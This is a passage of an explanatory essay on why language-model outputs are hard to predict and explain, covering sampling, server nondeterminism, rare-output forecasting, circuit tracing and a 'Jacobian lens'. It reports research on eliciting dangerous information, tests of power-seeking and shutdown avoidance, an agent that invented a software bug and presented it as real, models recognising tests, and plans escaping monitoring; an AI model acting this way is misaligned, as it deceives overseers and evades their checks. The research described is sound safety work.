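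The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that a complex, opaque algorithm does not excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a second circular, 2023-03, it warned them not to tick reasons on a sample form if those were not the real reasons. The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

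Withdrawing guidance doesn't repeal the Act or the regulation, so lenders still have to give reasons. According to WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*, the CFPB amended its equal-credit rules in April 2026 to restrict special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups, but that is separate from the duty to give reasons. Lenders now have less official advice about opaque models, but a lender that can't identify its real reasons for a refusal still can't comply with that duty.

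The European and American rules do not require a lender to tell applicants when an equally accurate model would have approved them. A person in group 5 of the loan example could receive a truthful explanation that satisfies the law and never learn that the decision depended on an almost arbitrary choice of cut-off.

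## Predicting what a model will output before running it

In the loan example, anyone who knows the cut-off and how much an applicant owes can predict the decision without a computer. A large language model also has fixed weights, and it turns a prompt into an answer by ordinary arithmetic. Yet even its makers usually have to run it to find out what it will answer, and a second run on the same prompt may give a different answer. Engineers know how to remove this variation, but predicting the answer without running the model is much harder.

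### Sampling

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

*pᵢ* = e^(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σ*ⱼ* e^(*zⱼ*/*T*)

Here *zᵢ* is the score of token *i*, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that the user or operator chooses. The software draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. With only three possible tokens, whose scores are 2.0, 1.5 and 0, the probabilities would be:

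| Temperature | Score 2.0 | Score 1.5 | Score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47% | 36% | 17% |
| 1 | 57% | 35% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The formula can't divide by zero, so at temperature 0 the software simply picks the token with the highest score.

A long answer is hard to predict word for word because each token has a small chance of being different. If every token in a 50-token answer has a probability of 0.9 given the tokens before it, the whole answer has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. It would appear about once in 200 runs, even if it were the most likely answer. Even with a probability of 0.99 per token, a 500-token answer would appear in less than 1% of runs. The content can be easier to predict than the wording, because many alternatives may mean the same thing.

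A computer calculates the draws from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed produces the same draws. But a model often doesn't repeat itself exactly, even with a fixed seed or a temperature of 0. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this happens because a seed controls only the sampling and has no effect on differences in the arithmetic.

### Rounding and server load

Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. Language models often use a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two to three significant digits, and they add thousands of products at a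 time.

The usual explanation for why the order of additions changes from one run to the next is that a graphics processor does many calculations in parallel, and the order depends on how it schedules them (Yuan, Li and colleagues, *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, 2025). *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) argues that this explanation misses the main cause. When the company's researchers repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one graphics processor, the results were identical to the last digit.

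They traced the variation to the number of other people using the server. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes with the traffic. To keep the whole processor busy, the software divides long sums into parts differently for small and large batches. The number of requests can therefore change the order of the additions, which changes the rounding, but the text of other users' requests doesn't affect the answer.

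The researchers asked Qwen3-235B, a large public model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The researchers then replaced the routines for adding numbers with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

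Rounding can change a token only when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" was ahead, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Once the first token differs, the model continues from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared answers that a model wrote with and without other requests in the batch. The two versions usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but soon after the first difference, most pairs had almost nothing in common word for word.

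These differences can affect whether an answer is right. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations, and the length of its answers typically varied by about 9,000 tokens. The competition has only 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1 point. When the model used 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven digits, the variation in accuracy disappeared on the competition problems and nearly disappeared on the larger set.

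Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Detent* that changing only the load on a server changed a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5%).

Operators can now switch this variation off. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, has a setting for this, described on the *batch invariance* page of its documentation. With the setting on and a fixed seed, even answers sampled at a temperature of 0.7 should be repeatable. However, making answers repeatable slows the server down. In one test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, all of them had to use the slower routines, and the rate fell to 415 tokens per second.

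Gond and colleagues therefore let the model write quickly, then recheck short stretches of the text using a fixed order of addition and rewrite from the first mismatch. More than half of requests needed no rewriting. Xin and colleagues instead fix in advance which fast routines the software may choose. Their system takes 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing repeatable modes. The output is guaranteed to be repeatable only while the operator keeps the same hardware, software and settings.

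### Small changes of wording

A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt may still give a very different answer to a similar prompt. Changing a word in the prompt changes the numbers throughout the network, including the final scores. In the three-token example, if a rewording lowered the top score from 2.0 to 1.4, the model would choose the second token at temperature 0 and continue the answer from there. Image classifiers have a related weakness, which adversarial examples exploit.

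*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which slightly altered prompts led to very different results, and evidence that a model can solve hard problems and still fail easy ones of the same kind. Those studies date from 2022 to 2024, and newer models may be less sensitive to small prompt changes.

An experiment at the AI company Anthropic shows the effect of wording on a larger scale. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for the same dangerous information for each of 19 topics, then measured how likely other models were to reveal the information in response to each prompt. Many prompts had a tiny but non-zero chance of success, and much of the total risk often came from the few most effective ones. Someone who tried a handful of prompts and got only refusals would learn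 little about those few.

### Whether a short cut exists

Some calculations have a shortcut. For example, the sum of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 is 1,000 × 1,001 / 2, so nobody needs to add them one by one. Stephen Wolfram called a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut and the only way to find out what it will do is to run it. If language models were irreducible, predicting a model's answer would take as much computation as producing it.

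Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, lists Wolfram's principle among the established results related to his claim that people can't predict advanced AI. But the principle doesn't show that any particular trained network is irreducible, and the common technique of speculative decoding suggests that partial shortcuts exist. A small model, which needs less compute, predicts the next few tokens that a large model will generate. The large model then checks these predictions together, which is faster than generating the tokens one at a time. According to Gond and colleagues, the predictions usually cover only two to eight tokens, because the large model rejects many of them. The small model can therefore predict part of the output, but not reliably over long stretches.

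Even when a process is irreducible in detail, its large-scale behaviour can be predictable. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, the family of grids that includes the Game of Life. They found that a simpler automaton can reproduce the large-scale behaviour of some irreducible automata without tracking individual cells.

Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, from 1953. It applies to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack, such as whether the program ever outputs the word "yes". According to the theorem, no single procedure can correctly decide such a property for every possible program. The difficulty is that a program may run forever, so one that has not output "yes" after a year might still do so later.

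The theorem doesn't rule out deciding the question for a particular program, and a language model with a maximum answer length always stops. If the seed and the order of the additions are fixed, running the model once shows what it will answer to a given prompt. Whether *any* prompt would produce a certain answer is also decidable in principle, because a maximum prompt length makes the number of prompts finite. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, far too many to try.

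A cleverer search may not help much in the worst case. Layers of units like those in the stairway-light example can represent any logical formula, so a method that could always tell whether some input produces a particular output could also tell whether any given formula can be made true. Every known method for doing that takes exponentially longer as the hardest formulas get larger. For a finite network, the obstacle is therefore computing time. Rice's theorem becomes more relevant when a model can write and run its own programs with no limit on time or memory.

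Yampolskiy argues that nobody can consistently predict exactly what a system smarter than any human will do, even if they know its goals. A person who could accurately predict its every decision could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter than any human. He accepts that people may still predict its decisions better than chance, and that they can often foresee the outcome. For example, the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not tell which moves it would make, but they could predict that it would try to win.

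The proof applies only to people who predict by their own judgement. A clerk with the weights and unlimited time could calculate every output without being clever, but that would be running the system by hand. The proof also shows only that people can't predict *all* of the system's decisions. A beginner, for example, can predict a grandmaster's next move when only one move is legal. Intelligence can't be the whole explanation either, since the models in these experiments made mistakes in school mathematics and people still couldn't predict which ones.

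### Average performance and single answers

Developers can often forecast how well a model will do on average before they train it. They rely on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to smaller models that relate the average loss to the amount of computing, data and weights used in training. Suppose the loss on new text falls by 10% with every tenfold increase in computing, and three small models had losses of 3.00, 2.70 and 2.43. The next model should then have a loss of about 2.19. (The figures are invented, and real curves flatten out as they approach a minimum.)

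A language model with a loss of 2.19 typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 11%. A user can't tell from this whether the model will correctly answer a particular question about tax law. Similarly, a forecast of births can be right about the total without identifying the individuals.

Pacchiardi and colleagues tested how well small models called assessors can estimate the chance that a particular language model will answer a question correctly, before the language model has seen it. They combined 41 language models with four ways of turning a question into numbers and three standard prediction methods, which made 492 pairs of a language model and an assessor. Each assessor learned from its language model's record on part of a set of 11,383 exam-style questions.

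On held-out questions from the same set, most assessors performed close to chance, though the best reached an AUC of nearly 0.7. The assessors did worse on a different set of reasoning problems.

The researchers also calculated how many questions a model could answer if an operator required a certain accuracy. The most accurate language model was right about 75% of the time. An operator who requires 90% accuracy could let a model answer only the questions to which the assessor gives a high chance of success, and send the rest to a person. With the best pairs of model and assessor, the model could still answer a good share of the questions at a required accuracy of 80%, but that share fell drastically at 90% and was close to zero above 95%.

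Such predictions matter because a less accurate system can be safer if people know when it will fail. Pacchiardi and colleagues compare a self-driving car that often misses pedestrians at night, when the driver can take over, with one that makes fewer mistakes but at random.

Success on single questions may be more predictable than the low scores suggest, because the assessors were simple and were given only the text of the question. The benchmark also allows assessors that use the language model's internal activity. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite an earlier assessor that predicted success on more than 100 tasks better than the language models' own confidence did. They also cite a study in which models learned to estimate their own chance of success but struggled with new kinds of task. People may be no better at this. In a test by the researcher Nicholas Carlini, they were only slightly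 better than chance at predicting which questions GPT-4 would get right.

### Rare outputs

Rare outputs are also hard to predict, because a model may answer far more prompts in use than anyone can test. If a harmful behaviour occurs in one answer in a million, a test with 10,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of showing it. If people then use the model 100 million times, the behaviour will occur about 100 times.

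Finding no harmful answers in testing is therefore weak evidence of safety at this scale. If 10,000 independent tests produce none, testers can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A rate just below that would produce nearly 30,000 harmful answers in 100 million uses. Testers would need about three million prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million behaviour at least once.

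Jones and colleagues learn more from a small test by measuring each prompt's elicitation probability as well as recording whether it produced the behaviour. This is the chance that any one sampled answer to the prompt will show the behaviour. For a specific harmful answer, they can calculate it without sampling by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens, as in the 50-token example. This can reveal that two prompts that both led to refusals have very different chances of producing the behaviour.

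The method looks at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases. The following figures are invented:

| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | −2.91 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | −1.53 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | −0.83 |

Each tenfold increase in prompts halves the number of zeros. The score is −ln(−ln *p*), where *p* is the probability and ln the natural logarithm, and it rises by 0.69 at every step. Someone who has tested 1,000 prompts can therefore draw a straight line through the first two scores and extend it to the other two. In this case the test would probably show no harmful answers, but the forecast would include a prompt that produces a harmful answer one time in ten. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Extreme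 value theory, a branch of statistics, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions, but not all.

The researchers checked the method by using tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst prompt's probability among 10,000 to 90,000. Across all these settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For misuse forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of around 3,000 or more on average.

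Underestimating the risk is the dangerous error, because it makes a model look safer than it is. The method did this 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

A model can be likely to produce a harmful answer across many prompts even when no single prompt is likely to produce one. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues found the same pattern in their data.

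They also applied the method to behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. They wrote multiple-choice questions in which one option would give the AI more power, keep it from being shut down or let it copy important information elsewhere, and varied the standing instructions that describe the assistant's job and personality. Their forecasts of the highest probability that the model would choose such an option were off by 0.05 on average. But a model may behave differently when it can act freely than when it answers an invented question.

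All these experiments made forecasts for sets of prompts at most 1,000 times the size of the test, while going from 10,000 tests to 100 million uses is a factor of 10,000. The test prompts also came from the same source as the prompts in the forecast, but real users find new uses for a model, and an attacker can improve prompts that nearly worked. The true risk may therefore be well above the forecast.

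## Reconstructing the computation inside a network

An investigator can rerun a model and record every operation that led to an answer it has already given, provided the operator kept the random seed and fixed the order of the additions, but a person can't learn anything useful by reading that record.

A language model does about two operations per weight for each token, multiplying the weight by an input and adding the product to a sum. A model with 70 billion weights therefore does about 70 trillion operations for a 500-token answer. Reading them at one a second would take over two million years, and the reader would learn little, because a typical line would be something like 0.0317 × −1.204 = −0.0382, with no sign of whether it had to do with grammar, geography or arithmetic.

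Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to turn such records into steps that people can follow. Researchers look for circuits. A circuit is a set of components and their connections that carries out one identifiable piece of the computation.

### Why single units do not stand for concepts

Examining a language model one unit at a time to see which inputs make each unit active seldom works, because most units respond to a mixture of unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give superposition as a likely reason. A network has to represent more concepts than it has units, so it spreads each concept over many units.

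Suppose a layer has only two units but has to represent cats, taxes and rain. It can give each concept its own combination of activity in the two units:

| Concept present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 1 | 0 |
| Taxes | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Rain | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Drawn on paper, the three concepts are arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. To measure how strongly a concept is present, the next layer multiplies each unit's activity by the concept's number for that unit in the table and adds the products. If the text is about taxes alone, this gives 1 for taxes and −0.5 for each of the others. Replacing negative results with zero leaves the right answer, which is 1 for taxes and 0 for the others. But a person looking only at unit 1 would see −0.5 for both taxes and rain.

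The arrangement fails when too many concepts occur together. With taxes and rain both present, each measures 0.5 instead of 1. With all three present, the arrows cancel out and the layer looks the same as if none were. Superposition therefore works best for concepts that rarely occur together, and any one sentence involves only a few of the concepts a model can represent. Larger layers also reduce the overlap between concepts. Two random directions among 10,000 units typically overlap by about 0.01, compared with 0.5 for the arrows on paper, so a large layer can hold far more concepts than it has units, with little interference between them.

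### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers try to recover the arrows with a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It turns the activity *x* of a layer into a long list of numbers *f*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activity from the list. Each entry has its own direction, and the rebuilt activity *x̂* is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its entry. In the basic version, training minimises this loss:

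L = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ*ᵢ* |*fᵢ*|

The squared difference rewards accurate rebuilding, while the sum penalises every active entry. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the strength of the penalty.

The two units' activity for taxes was −0.5 and 0.87. If the autoencoder's directions follow the two units, it needs two entries of sizes 0.5 and 0.87, which add up to 1.37. If one of its directions follows the arrow for taxes, a single entry of 1 is enough. Both versions rebuild the activity perfectly, but the second has the smaller penalty, so training moves a direction towards the arrow without any label for taxes. Researchers then read the texts for which an entry is most active. If the texts have something in common, they treat the direction as an internal feature, meaning a direction in the network's activity that stands for something recognisable.

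The penalty also discards information. If a concept is present on its own with strength *s*, the entry with the lowest loss is *s* − λ/2. When λ is 0.2, a strength of 1 becomes 0.9, and any strength below 0.1 becomes 0. Ameisen and colleagues use a penalty that levels off for strongly active entries, which reduces the shrinkage but still discourages faint ones. Losing faint entries is a serious weakness when looking for a pattern that people have missed, because such a pattern may consist of hundreds of weak cues.

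The directions also depend on how many entries the researcher allows. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes with the word "during". No internal feature was active for all twelve, and features became more specialised as the number of entries grew. A general feature can also exclude the cases that a specialised one covers, so that it represents something like "American cities except New York and Los Angeles".

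### Tracing an output back to its causes

Even a perfect list of internal features would show only what is present in each layer. Ameisen and colleagues developed attribution graphs to find out how one feature leads to another. Each graph diagrams the steps behind a single output token.

They first built a replacement model. A language model alternates between layers that process the information at each token and attention layers, which move information from one token to another. The researchers trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder to reproduce the outputs of the processing layers from internal features, then replaced those layers with it. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active at each token. For a smaller research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in half of the test cases. The test excluded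 tokens that the original got wrong or gave a probability above 80%.

The replacement is not accurate enough to explain a particular answer, so the researchers correct it for each prompt. At every layer, they add the difference between the two models as an "error node". They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between each pair of tokens, and hold them fixed. The corrected version gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

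Fixing the attention makes tracing simple, because the total input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier ones. If a feature for Texas has an activity of 2 and its connection to a feature for saying "Austin" has a weight of 0.3, it contributes 0.6 to that feature's input. The researchers start at the output and follow the large contributions back to the prompt. They don't have to average over different orders of adding features, as SHAP does, because contributions to a sum don't interact. However, this method misses any interaction that works by changing the attention.

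A short prompt can produce millions of connections. Removing the least influential parts cuts the number of features about tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then sort the remaining features into labelled groups by hand.

The graph is still a hypothesis, because the replacement may reach the same output in a different way from the original model, as ProPublica's formula for COMPAS may have done. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen some of the features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

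### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The answer, Austin, seems to require two steps, but the model might have memorised that the words "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for saying the name of a capital to produce "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

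When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features became weaker, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. For a more specific test, they found the California features in a similar sentence about Oakland. They then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas sentence and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that result, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

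The same method can occasionally help with prediction. When the model wrote rhyming couplets, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" were often active before the second line began. In a sample of 25 poems, activating the features for a different word at that point made the line end with that word 70% of the time. Someone who can read these features can therefore predict the last word before the model writes the line. But the researchers found this kind of planning in only about half of the poems they examined.

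### Adding 36 and 59

At school, people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, writing down 5, carrying 1 and then adding the tens. Claude 3.5 Haiku gets the right answer by another method. One path estimates the size of the sum, combining "about 36" and "about 60" into "about 92". A separate path computes the sum's last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. The last layers combine these results to give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

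The final-digit path needs an intermediate step for the same reason that the stairway light needed a hidden layer. No single weighted sum can pick out exactly the pairs of digits whose sum ends in 5. The intermediate step uses features that work like entries in a memorised addition table, such as one for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9".

Suppressing the "ends in 6" features made the model answer 98, as though it had kept the rough size of the sum but added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91, so the reconstruction is close but not exact.

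When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for this conversation showed the same parallel paths and no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and separately developed its method of adding during training. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, can also differ from the computation that produces the answer.

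The addition-table features were also active in texts that contain no sums. For example, the "6 plus 9" feature helped to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume appeared in 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing the feature with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction to 1998. This use of addition would be hard to discover from the model's outputs alone.

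### What the graphs leave out

The researchers selected these examples from their successes. They report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Attention is one of the method's main gaps. When the model is asked in which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options, it picks the letter next to 1945. The graph shows that the model picked that letter because it belonged to the correct option, but not how the model identified the correct option. That step happened in the attention pattern, which the method copies without explaining.

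Error nodes also limit the reconstruction. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest replacement model had an average reconstruction error of about 22%. An error node influences later features, but researchers cannot trace what produced it or interpret it. When they studied a request for malicious code written in scrambled letters, almost everything active on the scrambled words was an error node, so they could not determine what triggered the model's refusal.

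A graph also shows only active features, although an answer can depend on other features being inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which its features for well-known people suppress. To explain a made-up answer about an obscure person, an investigator needs to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, and has to guess in advance which of millions of inactive features to examine.

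Reading a graph also takes considerable time and effort, according to Ameisen and colleagues. Even after pruning, it often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. The researchers made labelling mistakes even with addition, where they could check a feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. No such complete check exists for ordinary text.

The interventions support the broad outline of a graph more than its details. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once and reported results for the layer where the change had the largest effect. The same small changes had fairly similar effects in the corrected replacement and the original one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

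Outsiders can now look for such problems. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free version of the tools for models with public weights, and *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes tests on models with up to 14 billion weights.

### Several explanations of one network

More than one circuit may fit the same behaviour, a more basic problem that better tools would not remove. In the network for the stairway light, unit A adds the two switch positions, unit B is active only when both switches are up, and the output is A − 2B. One reader might conclude that A means "at least one switch is up" and B means "both are up", so the light is on when A is active and B is not. Another might conclude that B does nothing, because A alone determines whether the light is on: it equals 1 when exactly one switch is up and 0 or 2 otherwise. Both readings fit the recorded activity for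 all four inputs.

An intervention can distinguish between them. Raising B from 0 to 1 while one switch is up lowers the output to −1 and turns the light off, which could not happen if B did nothing.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether tests of this kind always leave a single explanation. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three units each, learned the same exclusive-or relation that governs the light. Many of its sub-networks reproduced the behaviour without error, and each of these could be interpreted in several ways.

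They also used a stricter test, in which they copied the activity of some units from one run into another and checked whether the output changed as a proposed algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms on the exclusive-or network, and each passed perfectly in several different places.

Redundancy is one way this can happen. Suppose the stairway network also has a unit C, which subtracts the bottom switch from the top one, and a unit D, which does the reverse. Negative results again become zero. The network adds C + D to its output, and the light is on if the total is positive. If either pair of units is removed, the other still gives the right answer by its own method. An investigator who stopped after finding one pair would correctly explain only half the network. The two routes from Dallas to Austin are a similar case in a real model.

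The result resembles the Rashomon effect, except that here a single model has many good explanations. It does not show how much the explanations of a large model would differ, because nobody can list them all. The exclusive-or network has 18 connections, which a researcher can keep or cut in 262,144 combinations. With 100 connections, there are about 10³⁰. Méloux and colleagues cite work by Federico Adolfi and colleagues for the conclusion that checking every circuit in a complex model is computationally intractable. Researchers therefore rely on shortcuts, such as testing one component at a time, which can find a circuit that works but can't guarantee it is the only one or the smallest. In the network with the redundant pairs, this shortcut would miss both C and D, because removing either one alone never changes whether the light is on.

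### Settling for part of the explanation

One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss accepting any explanation that lets researchers predict or control what they care about. Lindsey and colleagues compare their method to a microscope, whose value depends on the discoveries it makes possible.

This works well for an engineer but less well for an accident investigator. If two circuits explain the same output, an engineer can use whichever predicts the effect of a repair. An investigator has to establish what the system did, and so needs to know whether one circuit, the other or both produced the output. Méloux and colleagues mention a stricter approach for such purposes, which is to accept an explanation only if it passes several kinds of test.

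Researchers still aim to reverse-engineer whole networks by splitting them into components, describing each one, working out how the components interact and checking the result. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets out this approach in detail. But some of the most informative recent work answers the narrower question of which concepts a model is using at a given moment.

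### Reading unspoken words

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that needs neither a replacement model nor labels written by hand. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they calculate how a tiny change in the activity there would change the activity in the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. This is a gradient, like those behind heat maps, but they average it over 1,000 prompts:

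J*ₗ* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(*l*)

Here *h*(*l*) is the activity in layer *l*. Multiplying a layer's activity by J*ₗ*, and then by the matrix the model uses to turn final activity into token scores, gives a ranked list of words. Such activity tends to make the model output these words at some point, whether or not it does so this time. The gradients are averaged over prompts because a gradient from one prompt would mix this general tendency with the activity's particular effect in that prompt.

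When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows the word "spider" in the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. When the larger model Claude Opus 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49 in later layers.

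The researchers repeated the swap on 50 two-step questions. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each gave the answer that fitted the new concept in 70% of cases, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 54%.

Typically about 25 words are active at once in the middle layers, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in activity. To test whether the network's answers depend on this small part, Gurnee and colleagues estimated the direction of each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into the part that the lens can read and a much larger remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers prevented it from affecting the readable part.

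The researchers call this readable part a global workspace, after a theory that the brain makes information conscious by broadcasting it to many specialised processes. They are comparing what the information is used for, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

### Computation outside the workspace

Much of what the models do bypasses the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, although that task also uses the language.

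A model can also use information that does not appear in the lens. When the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length. But no numbers appeared in the lens until the researchers asked it how long a line was.

In a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active word directions at each token, over a range of layers. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, but the model answered multiple-choice questions and judged the tone of a text about as well as before. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary that this part of the activity is not involved in most of what a language model does.

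A partial explanation of a computation can still make correct predictions. If a model reasons with the same directions it uses for speaking, changing what it would say if interrupted should also change what it does when nobody interrupts. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by training Haiku 4.5 to reflect on honesty when interrupted during a task. They gave it tasks in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one, and asked for a progress report without asking it to reflect. On a scale from 0 (admitting the invention) to 1 (presenting it as real), the training lowered its average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 directions for words such as "ethical" and "truth" raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but had no effect on the model without this training.

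These results come from the company that makes the models. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that their questions were part of the reason the researchers revised the report. This scrutiny is useful, but it does not replace a replication. Lens readings are also available for public models, so other groups can check at least some of the findings.

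The lens lists words without showing how they relate, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" might belong to one thought or to several. Its readings are mostly meaningless in the first third of the layers, and the researchers cannot interpret some of the later ones. They also cannot yet explain what puts a concept into the workspace or predict which tasks will use it.

The lens can only label concepts with single words, because each of its directions stands for one token. This is its most important limit for finding patterns that people have missed. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text, shows up as two separate words. A concept with no name might appear as several loosely related words or not at all. Researchers who extracted new concepts from a chess network had to convey them through example positions instead.

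The same gap affects safety checks. In tests of how models behave, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" even though the model had not written that it recognised a test. Gurnee and colleagues recommend using the lens to flag such cases, but they do not claim that it would reveal every harmful plan, because a plan may lack a one-word name, and training may have made a harmful habit so automatic that it never passes through the workspace.

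## Written reasoning and activity logs as a record of the steps

A language model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer. Reading this text is much easier than tracing the model's internal features, and many researchers treat it as an explanation of the answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that, of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, 244 also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among the papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

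But a model produces its chain of thought in the same way as its answer, and nothing in this process checks the text against the computation behind it. The text can therefore misdescribe that computation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, when it had used a different method.

### Why long problems need written steps

A standard language model has a fixed number of layers, and information moves through them in one direction. A result from layer 30 can affect layer 31 and above, at the same token or at later ones. It can return to layer 1 only if the model writes it down, because each written token becomes part of the input for the next one.

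Suppose a problem takes 300 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a model has 100 layers that can each do one step. The model can't solve the problem in one pass, so it has to write down at least two intermediate results, one after step 100 and another after step 200. It could solve an 80-step problem in one pass without writing anything down. Real steps don't match layers this neatly.

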